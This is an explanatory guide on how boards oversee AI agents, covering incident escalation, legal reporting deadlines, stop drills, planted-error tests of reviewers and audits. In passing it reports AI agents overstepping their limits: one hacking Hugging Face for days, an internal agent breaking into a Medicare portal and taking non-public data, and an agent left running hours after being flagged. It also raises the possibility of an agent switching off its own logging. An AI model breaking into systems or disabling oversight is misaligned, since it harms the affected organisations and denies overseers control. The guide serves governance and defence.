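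A company can't rely only on its own software to detect failures. An OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face and kept hacking for days, and OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. A lender may likewise first hear of a fault from a customer, a supplier or a journalist, so staff who answer the phones need to know whom to tell.

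The duty manager should classify the failure by the worst plausible explanation, because an hour isn't long enough to find the real one. Someone can lower the classification later by giving a written reason. If it is already clear that the agent is harming people, containment should come before classification.

Engineers will want to fix the fault at once, but patching the agent before anyone has copied its current version could destroy evidence. Stopping the agent and making that copy is safe. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

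Duty managers also need to know that the board will support them if they stop the agent and the alarm turns out to be false. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that executives or directors accept more risk of brief outages on internet-facing services so that staff can fix weaknesses quickly. The lender's board could likewise agree in advance to accept a few hours without automated lending if an alarm proves false.

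The fuller report should mark every change from the first notice, including any estimate that was wrong. If the investigation drags on, regular updates keep it from being forgotten. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a staged scheme for providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, with updates every four weeks until they resolve an incident and a final report within 60 days after that. The lender could adapt this scheme, though weekly updates would be better for an agent that refuses thousands of people a day.

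The committee should minute its decision and reasons, since ignoring a clear warning exposes directors to personal liability. The executive who owns the agent shouldn't decide when to close the incident. Before closing it, the validators should check whether the same fault affects other systems, such as a second agent that reads the same credit files.

### What the first notice contains

Four hours after the alarm, the staff know little, and the notice should make that obvious.

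| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | Agent refused 50% of applicants from about 06:00; normal is 40% |
| Is it still happening? | No; stopped at 12:00 |
| Who may have been harmed | About 250 people, if the whole increase is wrong |
| Known | The increase began when version 7.5 went live |
| Suspected | The agent counts debts that applicants have repaid |
| Not known | Whether some groups are worse affected; whether approvals are wrong too |
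| Outside deadlines | Possibly 10:00 tomorrow or earlier, under EU financial rules |
| Decision needed now | None; the agent stays off overnight |
| Next update | 18:00 today |
| Sender | Duty manager, with a copy to the head of consumer lending |

The three rows for known, suspected and not known keep readers from mistaking a guess for a fact as the notice is forwarded. If the "not known" row is empty four hours after an alarm, whoever wrote the notice is probably overconfident. The notice shouldn't wait until the cause is known, because the director can already ask useful questions, such as why the agent went live without a retest.

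The notice also has to reach a person. An email to a shared address can sit unread overnight, so the sender should also phone the director, and call a deputy if the director hasn't replied within, say, 30 minutes.

### Who can send it, and what skips the usual layers

At the lender, the duty manager, the head of validation, the head of compliance and the head of internal audit could each send a notice without anyone's permission. The head of consumer lending would get a copy and could add comments, but could not delay or edit the notice. Other employees would need a confidential way to reach one of those four or the committee chair. EU whistleblowing law protects workers who report breaches internally, and the AI Act extends that protection to those who report breaches of the Act.

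Most problems can go up through managers in the ordinary way. Four kinds of event should go straight to the named director, whatever else the duty manager thinks of them:

- a death or serious injury in which the system may have played a part;
- wrongful denials with a common cause;
- a stop command that didn't work;
- missing or altered logs.

A common cause matters more than the number of cases. Ten refusals that all come from one misread document will become hundreds if nobody acts, while 40 unrelated mistakes may be the normal error rate. A failed attempt to stop the system belongs on the list even if it happened in a drill and hurt nobody, because the board approved the system assuming that someone could stop it. If logs are missing, the lender can't find out whom it harmed, and it has to consider that a person or the agent itself may have switched the logging off.

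Hospitals need to apply the rule about deaths carefully. Suppose 700 patients a year develop sepsis, the alert misses 280 of them (40%), and 15% of those missed die. That makes 42 deaths a year after a missed alert, nearly one a week, even if the software works as well as the validators said it would. Most of those patients might have died anyway. The hospital could report a death at once if the software wasn't running properly or if staff had relied on the lack of an alert. Doctors could review the other deaths for a monthly summary.

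### Deadlines in the law

The AI Act row below follows the official text as of 27 July 2026. The other rows give the rules as they stood in 2025. Authorities often amend these rules, so a company should check for later changes before copying a deadline into its procedure.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | In force | AI error without a cyberattack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since August 2026, with little effect yet | Counts |
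| EU financial rules (DORA) | The firm becomes aware of the incident, then classifies it as major | 4 hours after classifying it, and at most 24 after becoming aware | Since January 2025 | Counts if it compromises systems and affects data or services |
| US 36-hour bank rule | The bank determines that a serious computer-security incident has occurred | 36 hours | Since 2022 | Counts if it materially disrupts the bank |
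| EU medical device rules | The manufacturer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Since 2021 | Counts |
| US medical device reports | The manufacturer or hospital becomes aware that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Manufacturer 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospital 10 working days | Yes | Counts |
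| US automated driving crash reports | The company receives notice of the crash | 5 days for serious crashes | Since 2021; amended in June 2025 | Counts, whatever the cause |

The financial rules are the hardest to apply to a faulty agent. The American 36-hour rule can apply without an attacker, since regulators gave a failed system upgrade as an example of a reportable incident. But an agent that refuses the wrong people while running smoothly may not disrupt the bank, and so may not trigger the rule. DORA, the EU's act on technology risk in finance, may not cover it either, because its definition of an incident depends on a failure of the firm's systems. Stopping the agent for several hours may count towards DORA's threshold for a major incident, which is a reason to warn the compliance staff but not to leave the agent running.

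Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. A misread payslip alone probably doesn't qualify, but if the mistake mainly affected one ethnic group, it could breach discrimination law and start the 15-day reporting period. *Draft guidance* from the European Commission, open for comment until November 2025, lists a broad range of causes, including misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply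 from August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December.

The European Commission's *Article 73* also shows that much of the reporting duty does not apply where other laws already require reports. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so the sepsis alert's supplier would report a death under the device rules. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and the lender may be one of them. Article 73 does not cover the delivery vehicle.

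### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The July 2026 amendment postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set the main duties on them, but the text from the Council of the EU (2026) doesn't give a new date for Article 73, which covers incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that provisions without a date of their own kept the general one, 2 August 2026. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for incident reporting, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same date for incident reporting on AI in products such as medical devices.

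There is probably almost nothing to report under Article 73 yet, because the definition of a high-risk system doesn't apply until the main duties do, in December 2027 for the lender's agent and August 2028 for the sepsis alert. The exemption for older systems will delay some reports further. This seems the most natural reading, but no court has confirmed it, so a company that has a serious incident before those dates should ask the authority whether to report it.

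The Act's separate duties on the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on the rules for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to align their escalation procedures with that guidance.

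### Working out a deadline for the board

None of the six rules in the table sets a deadline for telling the board. DORA comes closest, because it requires firms to inform the board of at least major incidents. The OCC's non-binding framework suggests that internal reports may include incidents and customer compensation, and that a bank may test its escalation arrangements, according to Morrison Foerster.

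A company can set its deadline for telling the director by working backwards from the shortest outside deadline that might apply. If DORA covers the lender, its first notice to the regulator is due at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident. Suppose lawyers need four hours to check and file the notice, the director needs four hours to ask questions and get answers, and eight hours may be lost overnight while senior staff are asleep. That leaves eight hours to tell the director, so a four-hour limit allows some slack. If compliance staff classify the incident as major before the director has been told, they should call the director immediately, because the regulator's notice is then due within four hours of the classification.

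The lender should measure its internal reporting deadlines from the first alarm. Several legal deadlines start to run only when the company "determines" or "becomes aware" of something, so a company that takes three days to determine that it has a problem can report it on the fifth day and still meet a 36-hour deadline.

Long legal deadlines are a poor guide. A hospital with 700 sepsis cases a year sees about 19 in ten days, so if its sepsis alert stops working and the failure takes ten days to be reported, about 19 patients go without the alert. The lender's board accepted 20 wrongful refusals a day, and the repaid-debt fault produces that many in about half an hour. The company should therefore set a short internal time limit for stopping the system, based on how fast it does harm, and a longer one for telling the director, based on the law and on how soon the director could help.

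### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb. This is normally the safe thing for a driverless vehicle to do after a crash, but it dragged her about 20 feet and caused further harm. She survived with serious injuries.

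More than 100 Cruise employees, including senior managers, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. In those meetings, Cruise staff played a video of the crash and expected it to show what had happened without explanation. Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

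| Authority | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 settlement, 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty, September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with losing permission to operate. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later, though the crash was not the only reason.

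Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting press reports that the taxi had caused the crash. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead regulators. The failure at Cruise differed from the one at Boeing, where safety concerns never reached the board. News spread quickly inside Cruise, so measuring only how many hours internal reporting took would have revealed little wrong.

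Article 73 expressly allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The first report can leave out what staff don't yet know, but it should include the most serious thing they do know. Before a company files a report, someone outside the press and legal teams should compare it with the internal incident record. A director can ask what the worst fact in the record is and where the report mentions it.

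### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In the second case, the main problem was slow reporting. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards for public models, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails tabled in parliament, which show how long the news took to reach the government.

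| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
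| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to detect the incident and another four to tell the agency. A 15-day limit like that in Article 73, if applied from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day, and the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff spent the next few days checking that the vulnerability was real before the news went to the top of government.

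The agency could have passed the warning on while it checked. A lender could face the same delay if the supplier of its AI agent sends fault notices to a general support inbox. The contract should name a contact person and a phone number, and the lender should test both.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying much the same. But nobody could have known in advance that the harm would be small, and others could have exploited the vulnerability for nearly three months.

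According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though minor in its direct effects. In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. An agency review also recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

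### Too many false alarms

Some managers will object, with reason, that reporting on suspicion floods directors with false alarms, and that directors will then stop reading the notices, as nurses come to ignore a sepsis alert that is usually wrong. Suppose the lender's monitors raise 3,600 alarms a year, 12 of which point to serious failures, and a director spends ten minutes on each notice.

| What goes to the director | Notices a year | Serious failures included | Director's time |
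| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every alarm | 3,600 | 12 | 600 hours |
| Alarms above a low threshold | 190 | 11 | 32 hours |
| Alarms above a high threshold | 45 | 9 | 7.5 hours |

Sending every alarm is useless, since only one in 300 is serious. Choosing between the two thresholds is harder. The low one takes about 24 more hours of the director's time a year and gives early warning of two additional serious failures, each of which could harm 1,000 people a day. That seems worthwhile, provided the director still reads the notices when 16 or 17 of every 18 are harmless. The figures are invented, but a lender can estimate its own after a few months by checking which alarms proved serious and which of those the threshold missed.

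The threshold should depend on harm, such as 50 people wrongly refused or any breach of lending law, and not on how sure staff are of the cause. It does not apply to the four kinds of event that skip the usual layers, which should be rare enough to justify a phone call. Boeing's later safety committee met roughly every six weeks, which is a manageable pace for directors, though the number of meetings is only a rough guide to how many notices it received.

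Managers may keep incidents just under the reporting threshold, as they might with risk scores. A validator should recount incidents close to the threshold, and the duty manager should add up all cases with the same suspected cause.

Events below the threshold can go into a monthly near-miss summary of about a page. A near miss is a failure that someone caught before it did harm, such as a batch of wrong refusal letters that a loan officer held back. The summary should group events by cause, because five harmless faults after five updates from the same supplier are a warning that directors would not get from any single notice. It should also list incidents that staff first classified too low, so that directors can see where the threshold failed.

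American aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976, partly by offering people who report their own mistakes some protection from punishment. A lender that disciplines everyone who reports a near miss will soon receive very few reports. The board also shouldn't set a target for reducing the number of near misses, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting them.

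## Checking that the controls work

A quarter with no reported near misses may mean that the lender's agent is running well, or that staff have stopped reporting problems. Directors can't tell which from the number alone. They need a short, regular report that gives them something to ask about. They also need people outside the lending business to test the controls, because a broken stop button can go unnoticed for years if nobody uses it.

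### One page a quarter

The risk staff should write the report, since the executive who owns the agent has an interest in how it reads. The lender's committee might get something like this.

| Line | This quarter | Question to ask | How the figure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results against limits | 2 wrong refusals in 600 checked (0.3%); limit 0.5% | Is the sample big enough, and is any group doing worse? | The true rate could still be above the limit |
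| Overdue validation findings | 1, by 20 days | What harm could it do meanwhile, and who agreed to wait? | Managers can move the due date |
| Exceptions | 2 | How often has someone renewed each one? | A permanent exception counts the same as a one-week one |
| Override outcomes | 45,000 decisions reviewed, 900 reversed; 12 errors left in 400 rechecked | How many errors did reviewers miss? | 900 reversals sound like careful work |
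| Incidents | 1 serious, 14 near misses | Who noticed each one? | A falling number may mean less reporting |
| Changes in autonomy | None | What does the agent do now that it didn't do at approval? | Permissions can stay the same while staff stop reading what they approve |

An exception is a permitted departure from the approved rules, such as letting a new version go live before the validators have finished checking it.

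A sample of 600 refusals is too small to be reasonably sure that the agent's true error rate is below the 0.5% the board accepted. If the agent got 1% of refusals wrong, a sample of that size would still contain two or fewer errors about 6% of the time. The agent could therefore be wrongly refusing 40 people a day, twice what the board accepted. If the measured rate stayed at 0.3%, loan officers would have to recheck about 4,000 refusals, which would take 800 hours, to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 0.5%.

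A model can also perform well on average but badly for one group. Lu (2026), in *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?*, describes a European bank whose new credit model cut approval times and kept forecast losses within limits. Two weeks after launch, a monitoring script showed that, even after allowing for income and credit history, the model was refusing more people in some poorer and more diverse postcodes, which the bank had just promised regulators it would support.

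In the override line, 12 errors in 400 rechecked cases is a rate of 3%, which would mean about 1,350 errors left among the 45,000 decisions. Even if all 900 reversals were right, the reviewers caught only 40% of the errors.

Lu's ongoing survey of 533 AI practitioners in four countries suggests that people often notice problems early but deal with them informally instead of raising them. A director can ask how many concerns staff formally raised last year and what changed as a result. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing for accountants, would ask when a system's metrics last showed a problem and how the organisation found out. If nobody can remember the metrics ever showing one, the alarm thresholds may be too loose.

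According to Morrison Foerster, internal reports under the OCC's framework may also cover concentrations and assurance results. A page about a single system won't show a concentration, such as five systems that depend on one supplier, so the committee should see a combined list at least once a year.

### Sixty decisions, traced backwards

An examiner may ask the lender to reconstruct a past decision, and the lender's internal auditors can try this first on a random sample. They start from outcomes, such as refusal letters and loan payments, and trace each one back to the agent's decision, the documents it read, any reviewer, the version running that day, the validation report for that version, and the board's approval. They should get the list of letters from the company that prints them and the list of payments from the lender's bank, because a sample drawn from the agent's own log would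 exclude any decision the log had missed.

The auditors should write down beforehand what counts as a gap. One workable rule is that a record fails if an auditor new to the case can't complete the chain in 30 minutes without asking the engineers.

If all 60 records are complete, the true gap rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three (3/60). At 10,000 decisions a day, that would be about 500 incomplete records a day. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 complete records. A single gap among the 60 raises the bound from 5% to nearly 8%, and somebody should find out the cause, because the same fault may affect every application that came in by the same route.

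A random sample can also miss a small group entirely. If 2% of applicants are paid weekly, there is a 30% chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them. The auditors can add 20 cases from decisions where problems are likely, such as those made in the week after an update or those that loan officers reversed. They should report these cases separately, since including them in the random sample would distort the gap rate.

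The hospital should start its sample from patients whom doctors treated for sepsis, because a sample of alerts leaves out every case the system missed. The delivery company could start from complaints, insurance claims and records of hard braking.

A complete record can still describe a wrong decision, as in the case of the misread payslip, so the auditors should pass some of the 60 cases to the validators to check whether the decisions were right.

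### A drill at 02:40 on a Sunday

Only the head of risk, one director and the auditor know the date of the stop drill. The auditor feeds the agent's monitor a false refusal rate of 50% and times the response.

| Stage | It ends when | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The duty manager acknowledges the alarm | 9 minutes |
| Authority | Someone with the power to stop the agent gives the order | 47 minutes |
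| Shutdown | No more letters or payments go out | 4 minutes |
| Fallback | A loan officer opens the first waiting application | 35 minutes |

In this invented result, the agent decided about 417 applications in the hour between the alarm and its shutdown. The engineers could truthfully tell the board that the agent stops in four minutes, but most of the delay came from finding somebody who felt entitled to order it to stop. The lender can easily fix that by confirming the duty manager's authority in writing and repeating the drill.

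The shutdown drill should stop the agent. If it ends with a phone call, nobody learns whether the stop button works or whether the software rejects pending applications when the agent stops. Stopping an agent that is working properly at night only delays a few hundred decisions until morning.

Shutdown drills on other systems need more care. The hospital can remove the sepsis alert from one ward's screens while a doctor watches the hidden output. This tests, without putting patients at risk, whether nurses learn of the shutdown and go back to scheduled checks. The delivery company can stop one vehicle on a quiet street and test a lost connection on a closed track.

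*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a real incident at OpenAI that can be broken down in much the same way. The company's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another 2.5 hours. A board told only the detection time would have thought the company handled the incident faster than it did.

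### Planting known errors

Human review is the hardest control to check on paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* argues that traditional compliance testing, such as working through a checklist, can't easily address the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. The EDPS published its own checklist in May 2026, which according to DLA Piper includes logs, trained users, performance indicators and the authority to suspend a system. A company could honestly tick every item and still not know how many errors its reviewers miss.

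The direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to give them some that the testers already know about. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the testers know. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws in their agents' work, and note that nobody has yet published such a test of human reviewers at these companies.

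Airports have the most experience of checking this way. Their X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the fake items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. But the screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images, some of which are unrealistically easy.

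Scoring an individual screener reliably takes many images. Buser and colleagues found that separating good performers from poor ones with modest reliability took about 100 projected images per screener. When a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which took between 159 and 324 images. The number rose over the years because most screeners were eventually catching nearly all the images, leaving little difference between their scores.

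At the lender, validators could copy 100 real past errors into invented applications and add ten a day to the review queue. If the team catches 62, its true detection rate is probably between 52% and 72%, though the airport results suggest it may be lower for errors nobody planted. Scoring each of the 28 reviewers on 100 cases would take 2,800 planted errors, or 280 days at ten a day. The lender should therefore use the team's result to improve training and workloads, and leave it out of individual appraisals.

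A lender that plants errors to test its reviewers should take three precautions. The software must block letters and payments for invented applicants. Reviewers should know that the lender plants errors, but not which cases they are. The queue should also contain planted decisions that are correct, because an officer who reverses everything would catch every error. Hospitals should use simulated patients in training sessions, because a false result in a real patient's record could get someone hurt.

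The lender should count the errors reviewers correct, not the errors they notice, because an applicant isn't helped when a loan officer marks a refusal "doubtful" but still lets it go out. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right.

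### Validators, internal auditors and outsiders

Internal audit should run the record trace. Risk staff can run the stop drill while an auditor times it. Validators are best placed to plant the errors because they know what a realistic mistake looks like. An auditor should check that nobody warned the reviewers.

Auditors and validators have different jobs, even when both look at the same agent. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7 in April, says internal audit would evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether people follow its policies, and would generally not duplicate validation. Where a validator would check whether version 7.1 reads weekly payslips correctly, an auditor would check whether anyone tested it before it went live and what evidence the validators had when they closed their last finding.

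Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports warnings from risk managers that US regulators are using internal auditors in place of supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. Staff may become less candid with an auditor whose findings go straight to the regulator, and the auditor may become more careful about what to write down.

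An outside reviewer can add credibility, but boards need to know what they are buying. Legara's *What boards should demand from AI* distinguishes an audit, which examines a system or its governance against defined requirements, from assurance, the formal opinion that results.

| | Internal audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Opinion under ISAE 3000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Whether the company's controls work as its policies say | Whether its system for managing AI conforms to the standard | A specific claim, such as "every refusal this year has a complete record" |
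| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| Access needed | Staff, systems and logs all year | Policies, records and interviews | Raw records, with a free choice of samples |
| Main weakness | The auditors work for the company | It doesn't show that any one agent decides well | It is only as useful as the claim |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the competence required of bodies that certify companies against that standard. ISAE 3000 is the accountancy profession's standard for opinions on matters other than historical financial information. It allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is close to a financial audit, the auditor states that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest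 the claim is materially wrong. Directors who see "assurance" in a supplier's brochure should ask which level the supplier obtained.

Neither product can certify that the agent will be right next month. Legara also acknowledges that the AI-specific methods within ISAE 3000 are still developing and that auditors vary in their skills in areas such as algorithmic bias. For now, outside auditors can most reliably assess questions with clear answers, such as whether records are complete or whether the company closed its findings on time.

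Because the company pays the outside auditor, the board committee should choose the auditor and agree on the scope, and any later cut to it should need the committee's consent. Pistillo and colleagues report that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the published version of the most extensive independent assessment so far of how AI companies automate their own research. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was also dropped midway.

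Outside reviewers aren't always more independent than internal ones. In 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered billions of dollars in false accounting that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed, and they took it to the board's audit committee after the finance chief asked them to wait. An opinion piece in American Banker is unfair to them when it lists WorldCom's internal audit among controls that existed on paper but weren't designed to challenge anyone. The lender's head of internal audit needs the same direct access to a director.

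### Erpenbach's objection

All of these tests check a system against the job the board approved. Erpenbach argued in *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 post on an Oxford law blog, that this may not be enough, because a system can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register while its practical role changes. For example, people start to defer to a tool that was meant to advise them, or a team starts using a model meant for summarising documents to rank them instead. A supplier's routine update can also change how the system behaves, and nobody reviews it again because the paperwork still points to the original approval.

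Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision, carries the same risk and is subject to the same duty as when the board approved it. Boards would consider reopening the approval after significant updates, changes of supplier or new connections to other software. They would also ask who now relies on the system.

The best reply is that companies need better process controls rather than a new category of review. This review is itself a process control, with a schedule, a form and a signature, and a busy manager could complete it as mechanically as any other. Good process controls already cover much of the problem. The lender scores its agent again after a change of purpose, and its auditors compare the agent's access rights with its approval. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends considering further analysis when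 a bank extends a model beyond its original use. Erpenbach concedes that approvals, audit trails and human oversight remain central to responsible use, and offers no evidence on how often roles drift unnoticed.

The reply works for changes that leave a trace, but some don't. For example, the hospital's bed managers might start using sepsis scores to decide who gets the next intensive care bed, without any software update, new access or override. All 60 records in the auditors' sample could be complete while the hospital rationed intensive care with a tool it had approved for prompting nurses.

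The auditors can find this out only by asking people. In ten of the 60 cases, the auditors could phone the person who used the output and ask what that person did with it and would have done without it. That takes a few hours and covers most of what Erpenbach wants.

### How many companies have these controls

The largest recent survey, by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and similar specialists, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. Of these, 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 36% said that people approve most AI actions beforehand, and 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to its leaders or a regulator. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss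 Expected ROI* reports that, in the full results, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process.

These answers come from individuals, so they don't show what share of companies have a control. Someone who doesn't know how to stop an AI system may have a colleague who does. ISACA also sells courses and credentials in AI audit, which gives it a reason to publicise gaps. Still, if the people who audit and secure a company's technology don't know how long a shutdown takes, the company seems unlikely to have rehearsed one recently.

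Other widely quoted figures are harder to weigh. Walker and Fallon Smith cite two surveys without giving a sample size for either. In EY's 2025 survey of senior executives, 72% had scaled AI but only a third had governance protocols in place. EY has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on such protocols. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% were using AI and 46% only partially understood the systems they had. The regulators have no such commercial interest, but their survey is two years old. Lu cites a KPMG finding that 39% of companies planned to bring AI risks and controls into their financial reporting processes within a year, which doesn't show how many did so.

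The evidence on hospitals is better because researchers asked them about specific checks. Among American hospitals that use predictive models, 61% test the models' accuracy on their own patients. None of these figures shows how many organisations have timed a shutdown or planted an error.

### What the checking costs

For the invented lender, a quarter's work might look like this.

| Task | Hours |
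| --- | --- |
| Trace 60 records at 30 minutes each | 30 |
| Stop drill, including the write-up | 20 |
| Prepare 100 planted errors and have reviewers handle them | 70 |
| Write the one-page report | 15 |
| Total | 135 |

The work in the table takes 540 hours a year and costs €32,400 at €60 an hour, which is less than the lender loses on seven defaults. Checking 4,000 refusals would take 800 hours and cost €48,000 each time, more than the table's total for a year. The board has to decide whether it wants that much certainty about its 0.5% limit or would accept a less precise answer. Outside assurance would be an additional cost.

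Small organisations need to do nearly as much checking as large ones to get the same assurance. A bank that makes only 200 loan decisions a quarter could check 60, find no gaps, and still be unable to rule out gaps in 8 of the 200, or 4%. That is only slightly better than the lender's 5%, for the same 30 hours of work.

Small banks can also spend too much. In 2025 the OCC reminded community banks that they needn't validate every model every year. It noted that some had built in-house modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed, without asking whether their risks justified it. It told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that it would not criticise them solely for how often or how broadly they validate, if their choice was reasonable for their risks. A small bank could sensibly trace its 60 records once a year instead of every quarter. It could also keep the AI as an adviser and let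 a loan officer decide all 200 cases. At 12 minutes each, that would take 40 hours a quarter, and the bank would no longer have to prove that it can stop an agent at night.

A small hospital can't avoid the problem so easily, because its sepsis alert is already only advice. It can share the cost of validation with hospitals that use the same software, and it can ask the supplier for test results from hospitals of a similar size. The stop drill is the cheapest test and the one to run first. It takes one evening on one ward, with a doctor watching the alerts hidden from the nurses, and will show whether the nurses know what to do when the alerts stop.
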